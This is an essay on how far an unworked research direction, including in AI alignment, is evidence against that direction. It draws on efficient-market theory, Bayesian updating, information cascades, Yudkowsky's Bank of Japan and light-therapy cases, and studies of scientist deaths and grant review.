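# When the absence of researchers is evidence against an alignment research direction

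## What an absence of researchers can tell you

Someone who finds a promising idea that nobody is working on has to decide why it has been left alone. Informed people may have examined the idea and judged it poor, or nobody suited to it may ever have looked. Economists know this puzzle from a joke in which one economist notices a $20 bill on the pavement and another replies that it can't be real, because somebody would have picked it up by now.

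It is silly to dismiss a $20 bill on a quiet street as fake because someone would already have taken a real one. People do find real bills, and it makes sense to pick them up. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when you can expect to do better than established practice, Yudkowsky (2017) reports asking a group of twenty people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street. Five had, one of them twice. But a bill that has been on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York for several hours is probably fake or glued down. It looks the same as the bill on the quiet street, but far more people who could see it and wanted $20 have walked past it.

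AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, even as the systems grow more capable. Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher, recalls that before 2015 a great deal of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. He asks whether he should have concluded at the time that there was no productive work to do in alignment, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. The same question applies to particular directions within the field. A direction is a line of research that several people could pursue for years, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A single experiment is too small to count. A direction is unworked if no one, or almost no one, is known to be working on it. A serious look is an examination by someone competent, thorough enough to decide whether to pursue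 the direction. Most of what follows depends on how many serious looks an unworked direction has had.

### Efficient markets and the cost of looking

The second economist is applying the efficient-market hypothesis rather too literally. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. This means that traders cannot use what they know to predict average price changes. Prices may still jump or crash, as long as nobody could have predicted it.

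Competition among traders removes opportunities to profit from underpriced shares. If some traders learn that a company will do better than its share price implies, they buy shares and push the price up until it reflects the news. John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, attributes this to competition, relatively free entry and cheap information. He reports that, in decades of tests, professional fund managers have not systematically beaten an unmanaged, diversified portfolio.

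If trading costs nothing, everyone has all the information for free and everyone agrees on its implications, prices will reflect that information and the market will be efficient. No real market meets these conditions, but Fama argued that none has to, since it may be enough that "sufficient numbers" of investors have ready access to the information. He also called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. It held up well in tests against past prices and public announcements, and the only exceptions he found involved information that few people had.

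*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a deeper difficulty. Gathering information costs money. If prices revealed everything traders had found out, anyone could learn it from the prices for free, so the traders who paid for it would gain no advantage and would stop. Prices would then contain no information, and someone could profit by gathering it again. A market in which prices reveal everything therefore can't reach a stable equilibrium.

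In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone who pays a cost *c* can observe part of the risky asset's return in advance; the rest is unforeseeable. Traders who pay will buy when the news is good, which raises the price, and traders who have not paid try to infer the news from the price. They can do so only imperfectly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and a high price may just reflect a short supply. As more traders pay, the price gives more away and the advantage of paying shrinks, until both groups do equally well. What is left over is, in the phrase of Grossman and Stiglitz, an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". They had no general proof, but in the case that they could solve, and as long as some traders pay and others do not, the share of the variation in the observable part that the price fails to reveal is

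(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where *a* measures the traders' aversion to risk and *n* is the variance of the observable part of the return divided by the variance of the unforeseeable part. When *c* is small, doubling the cost of finding out roughly doubles what the price leaves out. By the time of his second survey, Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, was himself attaching a precondition about information and trading costs to the strong form of the hypothesis.

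Nearly the same argument applies to research. Judging a direction properly can take weeks or months. If every researcher assumed that a neglected direction had already been judged and rejected, nobody would spend that time, and neglect would no longer reflect anyone's judgment. Some researchers must therefore find it worthwhile to investigate neglected directions, which requires that some of those directions be good. We should expect more good neglected directions where judging them takes more work.

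### When an empty field resembles the station floor

Applying the efficient-market idea to research means replacing traders with researchers, and profit with whatever researchers work for, such as publications, credit, a salary, or the good that a result might do. A share price is set by thousands of trades, so it reflects how good people think the company is. A research direction that nobody works on has no comparable number. You can infer at most that everyone who considered it put it below their own threshold for starting work, and you often don't know whether anyone considered it.

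An absence of researchers is stronger evidence against a direction when the field closely resembles a stock exchange. Most of the conditions below are adapted from Yudkowsky's list of the features that make short-term share prices so hard to beat.

- There must be enough competent searchers. Trading firms offer physics PhDs millions of dollars to come and hunt for pricing errors. A direction that straddles two disciplines may have only a handful of people in the world who could assess it.
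- Rewards must follow value. A trader who spots an error in a price collects money for it, and the trade corrects the error. A researcher's reward is looser: a useful result can be hard to publish, and a publishable one can be useless. Where nobody gains from putting a mistake right, it can persist in full view, as critics said of Japan's central bank.
- The people who see an opportunity must be free to take it. Thousands of traders can each act on an error, and no central authority can veto them all. A researcher may need a grant committee, a supervisor, or access to somebody else's computers.
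- Feedback has to arrive. Traders learn quickly whether they were right, so poor judges improve or lose their money. If a direction needs ten years to prove itself, a community can go on misjudging such directions for a long time without noticing.
- The judgments must be independent. Ten people who each examined a direction are worth more than ten people who all heard that it was hopeless from the same colleague.
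- Enough time must have passed since the direction became possible. The bill in the station has to have lain there for hours. If a direction depends on a tool that appeared last year, people have had one year in which to find it, however clever they are.

No research field meets all of these conditions as well as the market for large company shares does, but few fail all of them. The useful question is therefore how much an absence of researchers should change your view of a research direction, and putting in numbers helps answer it.

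### The inference as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is that *n* people have taken a serious look at a direction and none of them has taken it up. Let *g* be the probability that one look leads to take-up if the direction is good, and *b* the probability if it is bad. Then

odds after n looks = odds before × ((1 − g) / (1 − b))^n

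where "odds" means the probability that the direction is good divided by the probability that it is bad.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one candidate direction in ten is good, and that a researcher who looks at a direction takes it up 30% of the time if it is good and 5% of the time if it is bad. Before anyone looks, the probability that a direction is good is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A researcher passes on a good direction 70% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The probability falls to 7.6% after one pass, 4.3% after three, and 0.5% after ten.

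One person passing on a direction is weak evidence against it, because competent people often pass on good directions. They have other projects, or the direction doesn't suit their skills, or they misjudge it. If ten people pass, the evidence is strong, at least on these figures. In the right-hand column below, the only change is that researchers take up good directions hardly more often than bad ones, as might happen where their rewards have little to do with a direction's value.

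| Serious looks without take-up | Take-up 30% if good, 5% if bad | Take-up 6% if good, 5% if bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9.1% |

In that second field, you learn almost nothing from ten looks without take-up. At the other extreme, if researchers took up 90% of the good directions they examined, a single look without take-up would cut the probability that a direction is good from 10% to 1.2%. This is roughly the situation on the station floor.

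The conditions in the list affect different parts of the formula. More searchers and more time raise *n*. Good rewards and feedback widen the gap between *g* and *b*. If people cannot enter the field, both *g* and *b* fall towards zero and the fraction approaches one, so even a thousand looks would barely change the odds. The fraction can be raised to the power *n* only if the looks are independent.

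The result is the probability that the direction is good, but the decision to pursue it also depends on the stakes. A 4% chance may justify a week of reading, but seldom a career. Anyone who has examined the direction personally also has evidence that the formula leaves out, which the discussion of interpretability's early history covers.

### Ten looks that count as one

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example of how badly independence can fail among perfectly rational people. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this and works out that the first tip favoured A. That tip and her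 own tip for B cancel out, which leaves the original 51% chance, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after. All hundred eat at A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

The formal version of the model is closer to research. People choose in sequence among very many options, only one of which is right, and they see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. If they chose independently, someone in a large enough population would be bound to pick the right option. But Banerjee proves that when they can see earlier choices, the probability that nobody picks it stays above some fixed positive level however large the population becomes. So a field can have many researchers and still have nobody working on its best direction.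 His everyday examples of people following a crowd include academics who work on a topic because it is "hot".

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and gave the phenomenon its usual name. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so many decisions carry the information of only a few. In their simplest case, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two people both reject, the third will reject even with a favourable signal, and so will everyone after. Cascades start early, and even when the signals are barely better than chance, the probability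 that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. They are also frequently wrong. When signals are right 70% of the time, their formula gives about a quarter of groups settling on the wrong choice.

Their example from academic life is the submission of their own manuscript to journals. A referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper will lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections will lean further. Only rejections can cascade, because the first acceptance ends the process. The same is true of an unworked research direction, which stays unworked only as long as every researcher passes on it.

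The ten looks in the earlier example may not be independent. Suppose a well-regarded researcher examines a direction and decides against it, and nine others examine it later, knowing this. Some of the nine rather like what they see, but each defers to the earlier judgment and moves on. An observer who counts ten looks arrives at 0.5%. If the nine would have passed whatever they had found, their decisions add no evidence, and the right figure is 7.6%, the one for a single look. Real cases will mostly fall in between, since people defer to different degrees. But the two figures differ by more than a factor of fourteen, so it matters a good deal what each researcher knew about the others' decisions.

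It also matters whether the researchers who lost interest gave their reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the three decades of work that followed, contrasts people who see only their predecessors' actions with people who also see the signals behind them. When people see the signals too, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right answer. A researcher who writes down what was wrong with a direction therefore helps the next person more than five who are only known to have lost interest.

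Cascades break easily because they depend on the first few decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to make people consult their own evidence again, however many have joined the cascade. They cite Iowa farmers as a possible example. Between 1928 and 1941, these farmers took an average of nine years to plant hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and they probably changed their minds when more information about its yields came in. If researchers began avoiding a direction because of a cascade, how long they have avoided it adds nothing to the case against it, and a modest new result may be reason enough to look again.

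### The same emptiness from two histories

The cascade models assume that each person can at least see the earlier decisions. Researchers usually cannot, because passing on a direction leaves no papers or talks behind. A newcomer who finds nobody working on a direction therefore has to guess why. The closest parallel in the 2021 survey is the gap in a job applicant's résumé. Field experiments have found that employers treat a spell of unemployment as a sign that other employers turned the applicant down. They are sometimes right, but an applicant who was ill or did not apply anywhere would have the same gap.

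Suppose you think it equally likely that nobody has ever looked at a direction and that ten people have, each independently, with the same take-up rates as before (30% if the direction is good and 5% if it is not). You then find that nobody has taken it up. This is some evidence that nobody looked, because ten people looking would have produced at least one taker 46% of the time. The probability that nobody looked rises from 50% to 65%, and the probability that the direction is good falls only from 10% to 6.7%. If you knew that ten people had looked, it would fall to 0.5%.

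Asking around is valuable mostly because of that gap. An abandoned draft, a failed grant application, or a colleague who remembers spending a month on the idea and can explain why it didn't work out would each be evidence for one history or the other. If the people best placed to have tried the idea have never heard of it, that is also evidence, and it moves the estimate back towards 10%.

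## Japan's central bank and lamps for winter depression

*Inadequate Equilibria* opens with two cases in which Yudkowsky, an outsider to both subjects, concluded that the responsible experts had failed to do something obvious. One concerned Japan's monetary policy and the other a treatment for winter depression. We can use later events to check, at least in part, how right he was.

### The Bank of Japan

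Yudkowsky needed an estimate of how fast a fully developed economy can grow. He decided not to use Japan's figures because he thought the Bank of Japan (BOJ) had been creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could possibly know this. Japan's population was shrinking and ageing, relatively few women had jobs, and regulation was heavy, so the slump had plenty of other possible explanations. Macroeconomists have thin data and a poor record of prediction. John had also caught Yudkowsky being confidently wrong before.

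Yudkowsky got the criticism from economists who write blogs, Scott Sumner in particular. He had seen some of them make correct predictions, and he could follow their reasoning. But the Bank's board presumably consisted of experienced monetary economists, and by his account trillions of dollars were at stake. It seems unlikely that they would get something so important so wrong that an amateur could tell.

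He answers that nobody stood to gain by correcting the Bank of Japan. Only the Bank can set Japan's money supply, and its governors receive no bonus when the economy grows. An investor who understood the mistake couldn't profit by betting against Japanese shares, because other investors understood it too and had already driven prices down. Such a bet wouldn't have changed the policy anyway. The government did press the Bank to create more money, but the Bank refused. Countries make their central banks independent so that politicians can't force bad policies on them, but this independence can also block good policies.

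The case helps distinguish market efficiency from two ideas that people often confuse with it. Japanese share prices may well have been efficient, meaning that an outsider could not predict how they would change on average. They already reflected the bad policy, and they rose sharply as soon as investors learned that the Bank would create more money.

A system is inexploitable if you can't knowingly gain much more of a contested resource than its other participants do. This can be true even when its prices are plainly wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who wrongly believe that prices can only rise. Ten thousand hedge fund managers can see that prices will fall. If the houses were shares, the managers would sell them short by borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price, and their selling would bring the price down. But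 nobody can borrow and sell somebody else's house, so the managers can only decline to buy, and the optimists bid against one another until half of them give up. The houses stay overpriced, and the managers can't make money from knowing it. Underpriced houses are much rarer, because anyone who recognises one can buy it.

Fees can also keep a wrong price from being corrected. During the 2016 US presidential election, one betting market put Hillary Clinton's chances at 60% and a larger one at 80%. Yudkowsky looked into buying at the lower price and found that, after fees, taxes and an $850 limit on each bet, he could expect to make little more than $30. Without those obstacles, other people would already have closed the gap.

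A researcher who thinks a fashionable direction is overrated, like someone who thinks a house is overpriced, has no way to profit from being right, so the direction can stay crowded for years. But a researcher who thinks a neglected direction is underrated can start working on it. By this reasoning, if people are free to enter and somebody will pay them, an absence of researchers should be stronger evidence that a direction is poor than a crowd is that a direction is good.

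A system is adequate at a stated rate if the people in it take all the obvious opportunities to produce some good at that rate or better. In Yudkowsky's example, medicine is adequate at a rate of 10,000 lives saved for $100,000 if no well-known way of saving that many lives that cheaply goes unused. You have to state the rate because any system is inadequate by a high enough standard. On Yudkowsky's account, Japan's monetary policy was badly inadequate at producing economic growth, yet it was inexploitable in money because only one committee had the authority to make the change that would have produced large gains.

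### Japan after 2013

Less than a month after the exchange with John, Japan tried something close to what the critics wanted. The new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had campaigned on monetary policy. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank set out to double the money supply by buying bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (economic output adjusted for inflation), which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. He takes this as a sign of how far below capacity the economy had been running.

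A single growth figure can't support that much. Economies often recover from slumps whatever their central banks do, and several readers who commented under the chapter doubted that Japan's slump had been so deep. One pointed out that Japan's GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States, where the period ended in a financial bubble. Japanese unemployment never rose above 5.6%, although an economy badly short of money would normally have high unemployment. Output per hour of work roughly tracked the average for developed countries. There was also a case for caution, since mistakes in monetary policy have done great damage in the past, and a bank that keeps changing its targets loses credibility. These comments make the Bank's alleged mistake look smaller, but they don't show that the Bank was right, as one of the critics acknowledged.

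Japan's record since then is mixed. The Bank adopted a 2% inflation target in January 2013 and hoped to reach it in about two years. According to Xinhua's *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved* (2026), the Bank could not say that underlying inflation had "generally" reached the target for nearly fourteen years, and external factors such as higher energy prices caused much of the recent inflation.

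In December 2024 the Bank of Japan published a review of its own policies. *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024) reports the Bank's conclusion that its easing had shifted people's expectations of inflation somewhat, but not enough to hold inflation at 2%. After years of flat prices, firms and households had come to expect that wages and prices would hardly rise, and the Bank could not change that expectation. In a separate analysis, Kihara gives the Bank's estimate that the stimulus raised the level of GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. Japan's GDP is a little over $4 trillion a year, so that is roughly $50 billion to $80 billion a year.

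The Bank was reviewing its own policy. Bloomberg's *Japan stimulus staved off years of deflation, BOJ study says* (2024) describes another study from the same review, which attributes up to 0.7 percentage points of inflation to the policy, and notes that the Bank's studies generally favour its past conduct. Arab News Japan's *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) reports complaints from outside economists that the review had neglected the policy's side effects. By then the Bank owned more than half of all Japanese government bonds.

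If the Bank's estimates are roughly accurate, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the mistake but probably exaggerated its size. Creating more money did help, and he was right that the board's expertise didn't guarantee it would do so. But he wrote of trillions of dollars, and a decade of gains at this rate comes to less than one trillion. His defenders could reply that the Bank acted about fifteen years too late, and that the same policy would have achieved more in the late 1990s, before people got used to flat prices. The Bank's finding about expectations somewhat supports this, although nobody can test it now.

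John's explanations have held up quite well too. In January 2026, long after the shortage of money had ended, the Bank forecast growth of only 0.9% for one fiscal year and 1.0% for the next (dpa-AFX, *Bank Of Japan Holds Key Rate; Lifts Growth Outlook*, 2026). This is about what you would expect if Japan's ageing population had been holding back growth all along.

### 130 light bulbs

People with seasonal affective disorder become depressed every winter and recover in spring. The standard treatment is to sit for about half an hour each morning close to a lightbox that delivers 10,000 lux to the eyes (lux measures how much light reaches a surface). Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had a severe case. An hour a day in front of a lightbox had not helped her, but a winter trip to sunny Chile had.

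Sunlight had helped Brienne and the light box hadn't, so the obvious next step seemed to be more light. Yudkowsky hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and 65 more in her bedroom, for about $600. He reports that her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015, and partly the following winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

Before buying the bulbs, he searched online for anyone who had tried this and found nobody. Later he spent $6 on a used collection of papers about the disorder. He found no measurements of how patients responded to more than 10,000 lux, and no experiment in which bright lights stayed on all day. He still thought there was about an even chance that some researcher had run the test.

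The writer G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to take down a fence until they knew why somebody had put it up. Yudkowsky uses the name "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence" for the corresponding argument that if a fence here were a good idea, somebody would already have built one. This argument is stronger than it may sound in the case of the lamps, because somebody could have built a company selling them. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that a treatment that worked where lightboxes fail could help 3% of Americans, or about 9 million people, for around $1,000 each.

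### Broken in one place or in two

Yudkowsky uses a deliberately simple model of academic research to explain how such an opportunity could survive. In the model, a project goes ahead only if an academic wants to do it and a grantmaker wants to pay for it. Academics want citations, and there are enough academics that someone will take up any visible project that promises at least two citations per day of work. Such projects are taken quickly because that rate is far higher than a typical paper's.

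Suppose that the grantmakers care only about health and will fund anything that buys a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY (a year of life in full health, or its equivalent), for $100. A project that would buy 1,000 QALYs per dollar can still go undone, even if everyone knows about it, because it would earn researchers too few citations. But it takes only one researcher who cares more about health than about citations to change this, since the grantmakers will fund the project. A second such researcher will take the next best project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and so the best neglected opportunities disappear.

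Suppose the grantmakers want prestige instead. Yudkowsky assumes that some funder will always pay $50,000 to be associated with Stephen Hawking. If a project would buy 100 QALYs per dollar but bring no citations or prestige, an altruistic researcher can't find anyone to fund it, and an altruistic grantmaker can't find a qualified researcher willing to do it. Either of them could fix the system if the other side worked properly, but neither can fix both sides alone.

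The figures are invented, and Yudkowsky admits that the argument is incomplete, because academia matches researchers with funders much less efficiently than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. The conclusion also depends on altruists being rare. If there are several on each side, they only have to find one another, so a field that is broken in two places may need someone to introduce them more than it needs reform.

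Yudkowsky did not expect to become rich or famous from his lamps, and he didn't try to interest a researcher in them. He thought that when something like this goes undone, there is usually a deeper reason than nobody having had the idea. But he didn't need to change the system to help his wife. He didn't need a grant or a journal, and no crowd of specialists was already competing to make her better.

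### The trial of bright rooms

Researchers eventually ran the experiment. *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial inspired by *Inadequate Equilibria*. Yudkowsky helped the researchers raise funds and contributed ideas to the initial design. The money came from a non-profit organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one private donor. This fits Yudkowsky's model fairly well, since the researchers and the funders both came to the project by an unusual route.

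Sixty-two patients started treatment in the winter of 2020–21. Thirty each installed 40 to 70 very bright bulbs in a room at home and spent at least six hours a day there, at least five days a week. The other 32 sat 20 cm from a standard lightbox for half an hour a day. All 62 were still taking part after four weeks, when they rated their own symptoms on a depression scale. Their average score at the start had been about 27 points.

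Scores fell by an average of 11.6 points in the bright rooms (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 14.7) and 13.2 points with the lightboxes (9.8 to 16.7). The intervals overlap heavily, and the gap almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients had been at the start. The trial was too small to detect a moderate difference, and the researchers ran no significance test on the comparison. They concluded that the treatments seemed similarly effective. The bright rooms did have the advantage of leaving patients free to get on with their day.

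The bulbs gave out some fifty to a hundred times as much light as the boxes, but they were on the walls and ceiling, while the boxes were right in front of the patients' faces. On average, only about 1,400 to 1,800 lux reached the eyes in the bright rooms. Multiplying brightness by hours gives a daily total only about twice that of the lightbox.

The most encouraging result for Yudkowsky's idea comes from within the bright-room group, where patients whose eyes received more than about 1,400 lux improved by 16.7 points and the rest improved by 8.9. Sandkühler and colleagues suggest that a brighter version might therefore beat the lightbox. It might, but they had not randomly assigned patients to brighter and dimmer rooms. Brightness depended on room size and where people hung the bulbs, and patients measured it themselves with a phone app. People with smaller rooms, or with the energy to arrange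 the bulbs well, may have differed in other ways that affected their recovery.

The trial also did not test quite what Yudkowsky had in mind. He wanted a treatment for people whom lightboxes had not helped, and the researchers did not limit the trial to such people. His narrower claim about them remains open, and individual reports can't settle it. One participant, commenting under *Preprint is out*, the announcement of the trial, called the effect of the bright room remarkable. But the lightbox group improved at least as much on average, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many patients would have recovered anyway.

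### Why nobody had tried it

Sandkühler and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the gap than Yudkowsky's. Until recently, lighting a room this brightly was too expensive. Cheap, powerful LEDs changed that, and the equipment for each patient in the trial cost about 350 euros. If they are right, the idea had only just become practical, so researchers had not been overlooking a usable treatment for decades.

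There was also more related research than Yudkowsky's search suggested. According to Terman's 2005 review, the first controlled trial, in 1984, used 2,500 lux in three-hour sessions, morning and evening. That is more light at the eye than the average bright room provided in 2020, for about as long each day. Many research groups then varied the length, timing and intensity of the treatment, and an analysis of 25 studies compared the results. In Sweden, patients with the disorder usually receive their treatment in a specially lit room. *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned fifty adults to such a room or to a waiting list.

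Sandkühler and colleagues found four studies of light rooms for the disorder, in which patients travelled to a clinic for sessions of up to two hours. So Yudkowsky was right that researchers had neglected his exact idea, a room at home that stays bright all day. But they had tried several similar treatments, and those results were relevant to whether his version was likely to be much better. Anyone who finds a direction that nobody has worked on should look for similar work, which may go by other names.

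If you learn that researchers neglected an idea because it used to cost too much, you are back at the probability you started from, which was 10% in the earlier invented example. Even a complete explanation of the neglect can't raise it further, because most untested ideas don't work especially well either. The bright rooms were a real gap in the research, and the first trial to test them found that they worked about as well as the existing treatment.

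Other researchers have nevertheless taken an interest. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025) cite the trial in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, their plan for a study of lamps that light a whole room with parallel rays, as the sun does.

### The dispute over modesty

Modest epistemology is the view that you should rarely trust your own judgment over that of experts or the majority. Yudkowsky quotes an extreme version from the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed adopting the average opinion of humanity on most issues and departing from it only for unusually good reasons. Finney argued that the average person would be right more often by doing this.

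There are good reasons to be modest about your own judgment. If somebody's view seems absurd to you, you may conclude that they reason badly, but they can conclude the same about you from the same disagreement. Feeling competent doesn't settle which of you is right. In the original study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves, those in the bottom half on a test thought they had beaten about 60% of the others. Those in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%, a difference too small for anyone to rely on the feeling.

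Yudkowsky thinks this kind of self-examination is mostly a distraction. Whether the Bank of Japan was likely to be right depended on its incentives, and you can study those without first deciding how intelligent you are. He defers completely to the market on short-term share prices, but saw no reason to defer that way to a committee whose members gained nothing by being right.

But the Japanese case is a poor test of the two views. Nobel laureates and other eminent economists, including Ben Bernanke, had criticised the Bank's policy, so a modest person could have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion simply by deferring to them. He concedes that when a government does try one of his proposals, it will be one of the most respectable, the kind a modest person would have least reason to reject. He also calls his opening example cherry-picked, and mentions that he once endorsed a contrarian theory of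 obesity that turned out to be badly wrong. Successes he selected himself can show that outsiders are sometimes right, but can't be used to estimate how often.

The two sides may disagree less about what to do than about what to believe. The bulbs cost $600. If relief from crippling depression was worth, say, $10,000 to the couple, a 6% chance of success was enough to justify buying them, even for someone who thought that doctors had very probably missed nothing. The disagreement matters much more when testing an idea takes years.

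Yudkowsky warns that once you relax your self-doubt even slightly, you can find an argument that almost anything is inadequate. Plenty of people can point to something foolish in the financial system but still can't double their money by trading large company shares. He doesn't think we should distrust all such arguments, because many systems really are inadequate. But his own explanation of the missing lamp trial shows how easily a plausible story comes to mind. Academics who want citations and funders who want prestige may well have played a part, but as long as bright light was too expensive, nobody would have run the trial even in a field with perfect incentives.

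## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

Yudkowsky's model of academics and grantmakers uses invented numbers, but economists have measured some of the same obstacles in real fields. One of the best measurements comes from the deaths of eminent scientists. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. The timing of a scientist's death usually has little to do with how promising the field is, so if outsiders arrive soon afterwards with good work, they probably hadn't been kept away by a shortage of good ideas.

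The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the relevant workforce, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61.

Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, used a text-matching algorithm to find related articles, and treated each cluster as a small field. This gave them 3,076 fields, with an average of 76 articles each by the year of the death. They compared these with 31,142 fields around 5,809 eminent scientists who had not died, matching them on the original paper's journal, year, number of authors and citations, and on the scientist's age. Until the death, the two groups of fields had grown and shrunk in much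 the same way.

After the death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer articles in the field than expected from the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and the increase kept growing for years. The total hardly changed, but the new articles were unusually good, at least judging by the citations they eventually received.

| Citation rank among all articles of the same year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
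|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three figures are too small to distinguish from zero. So the deaths increased the number of important papers without increasing the number of unimportant ones.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas, and the increase was in articles that cited none of the field's earlier literature. The neglected opportunity was to apply approaches that people elsewhere already knew to questions that already had plenty of researchers.

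### Why the outsiders had stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that most outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, rather than blocked by the stars from winning grants or publishing papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. In fields whose star had above-average citations, outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death, compared with about 4% in the other fields.

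After a star died, the star's co-authors may have kept outsiders out of some fields. Outsiders entered less often where those co-authors held most of the field's funding, sat on grant panels, or mostly worked with one another. Many of these differences are statistically weak, and they are only correlations, because well-connected co-authors were not randomly assigned to fields.

It is unclear whether science would be better off if eminent scientists retired sooner. Azoulay and colleagues suggested in a 2015 working paper that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published version they declined to draw any policy conclusion. The newcomers had not increased their total output, so their articles in the star's field replaced articles they would have written elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable those would have been. The fields that gained most had also been losing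 momentum in the star's last years. And a star who protects a young field from distraction may help it grow.

The size of the effect is the most useful result for judging an unworked direction. Suppose papers in the top 1% represent the good ideas. Outsiders wrote 38% more of them after the star died, so the star's presence had been suppressing a little over a quarter of those they would otherwise have written. In the earlier invented example, the same reduction lowers the take-up rate for good directions from 30% to about 22%. The rate for bad ones stays at 5%, because outsiders' weakest papers did not increase. After ten looks without take-up, the probability that the direction is good is then 1.5% instead of 0.5%.

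That is three times as high but still very low. The calculation is crude, because citations are a poor measure of value and these fields were busy. Even so, an obstacle of this size would not by itself make an empty direction promising.

### How reviewers score unusual proposals

Researchers often have to persuade a panel to fund a new idea before they can pursue it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report an experiment they ran inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

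To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in any earlier article in PubMed, the main database of medical research. Among proposals on similar topics by authors with similar records, the most novel scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

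This result is weaker than it looks. The experiment randomized the reviewers but could not randomize the novelty of the proposals. The estimate also uses only the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough information about the proposal's author. Without the statistical adjustments, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could be due to chance. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper from the same experiment, describes the effect in less dramatic terms, reporting that a proposal one standard deviation more novel is expected to rank 4.5 percentile points lower.

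Reviewers may be right to give very novel proposals lower scores, because such projects may fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, since nobody observed the proposals' true quality, but they think it more likely that reviewers misjudge ideas outside what they know. If so, reviewers would mark down good and bad novel ideas alike, and a lack of funded work in a very unusual direction would be weak evidence of its quality.

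The experiment gives firmer evidence that working close to a proposal's subject makes reviewers harsher, because the assignment was random. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. The most likely explanation is that specialists notice more flaws. Someone who asks the nearest expert about a neglected direction should therefore expect a less favorable answer than a researcher from another department would give. The expert may well be right, but would have been somewhat critical of any proposal on the subject, including the ones that people went on to pursue.

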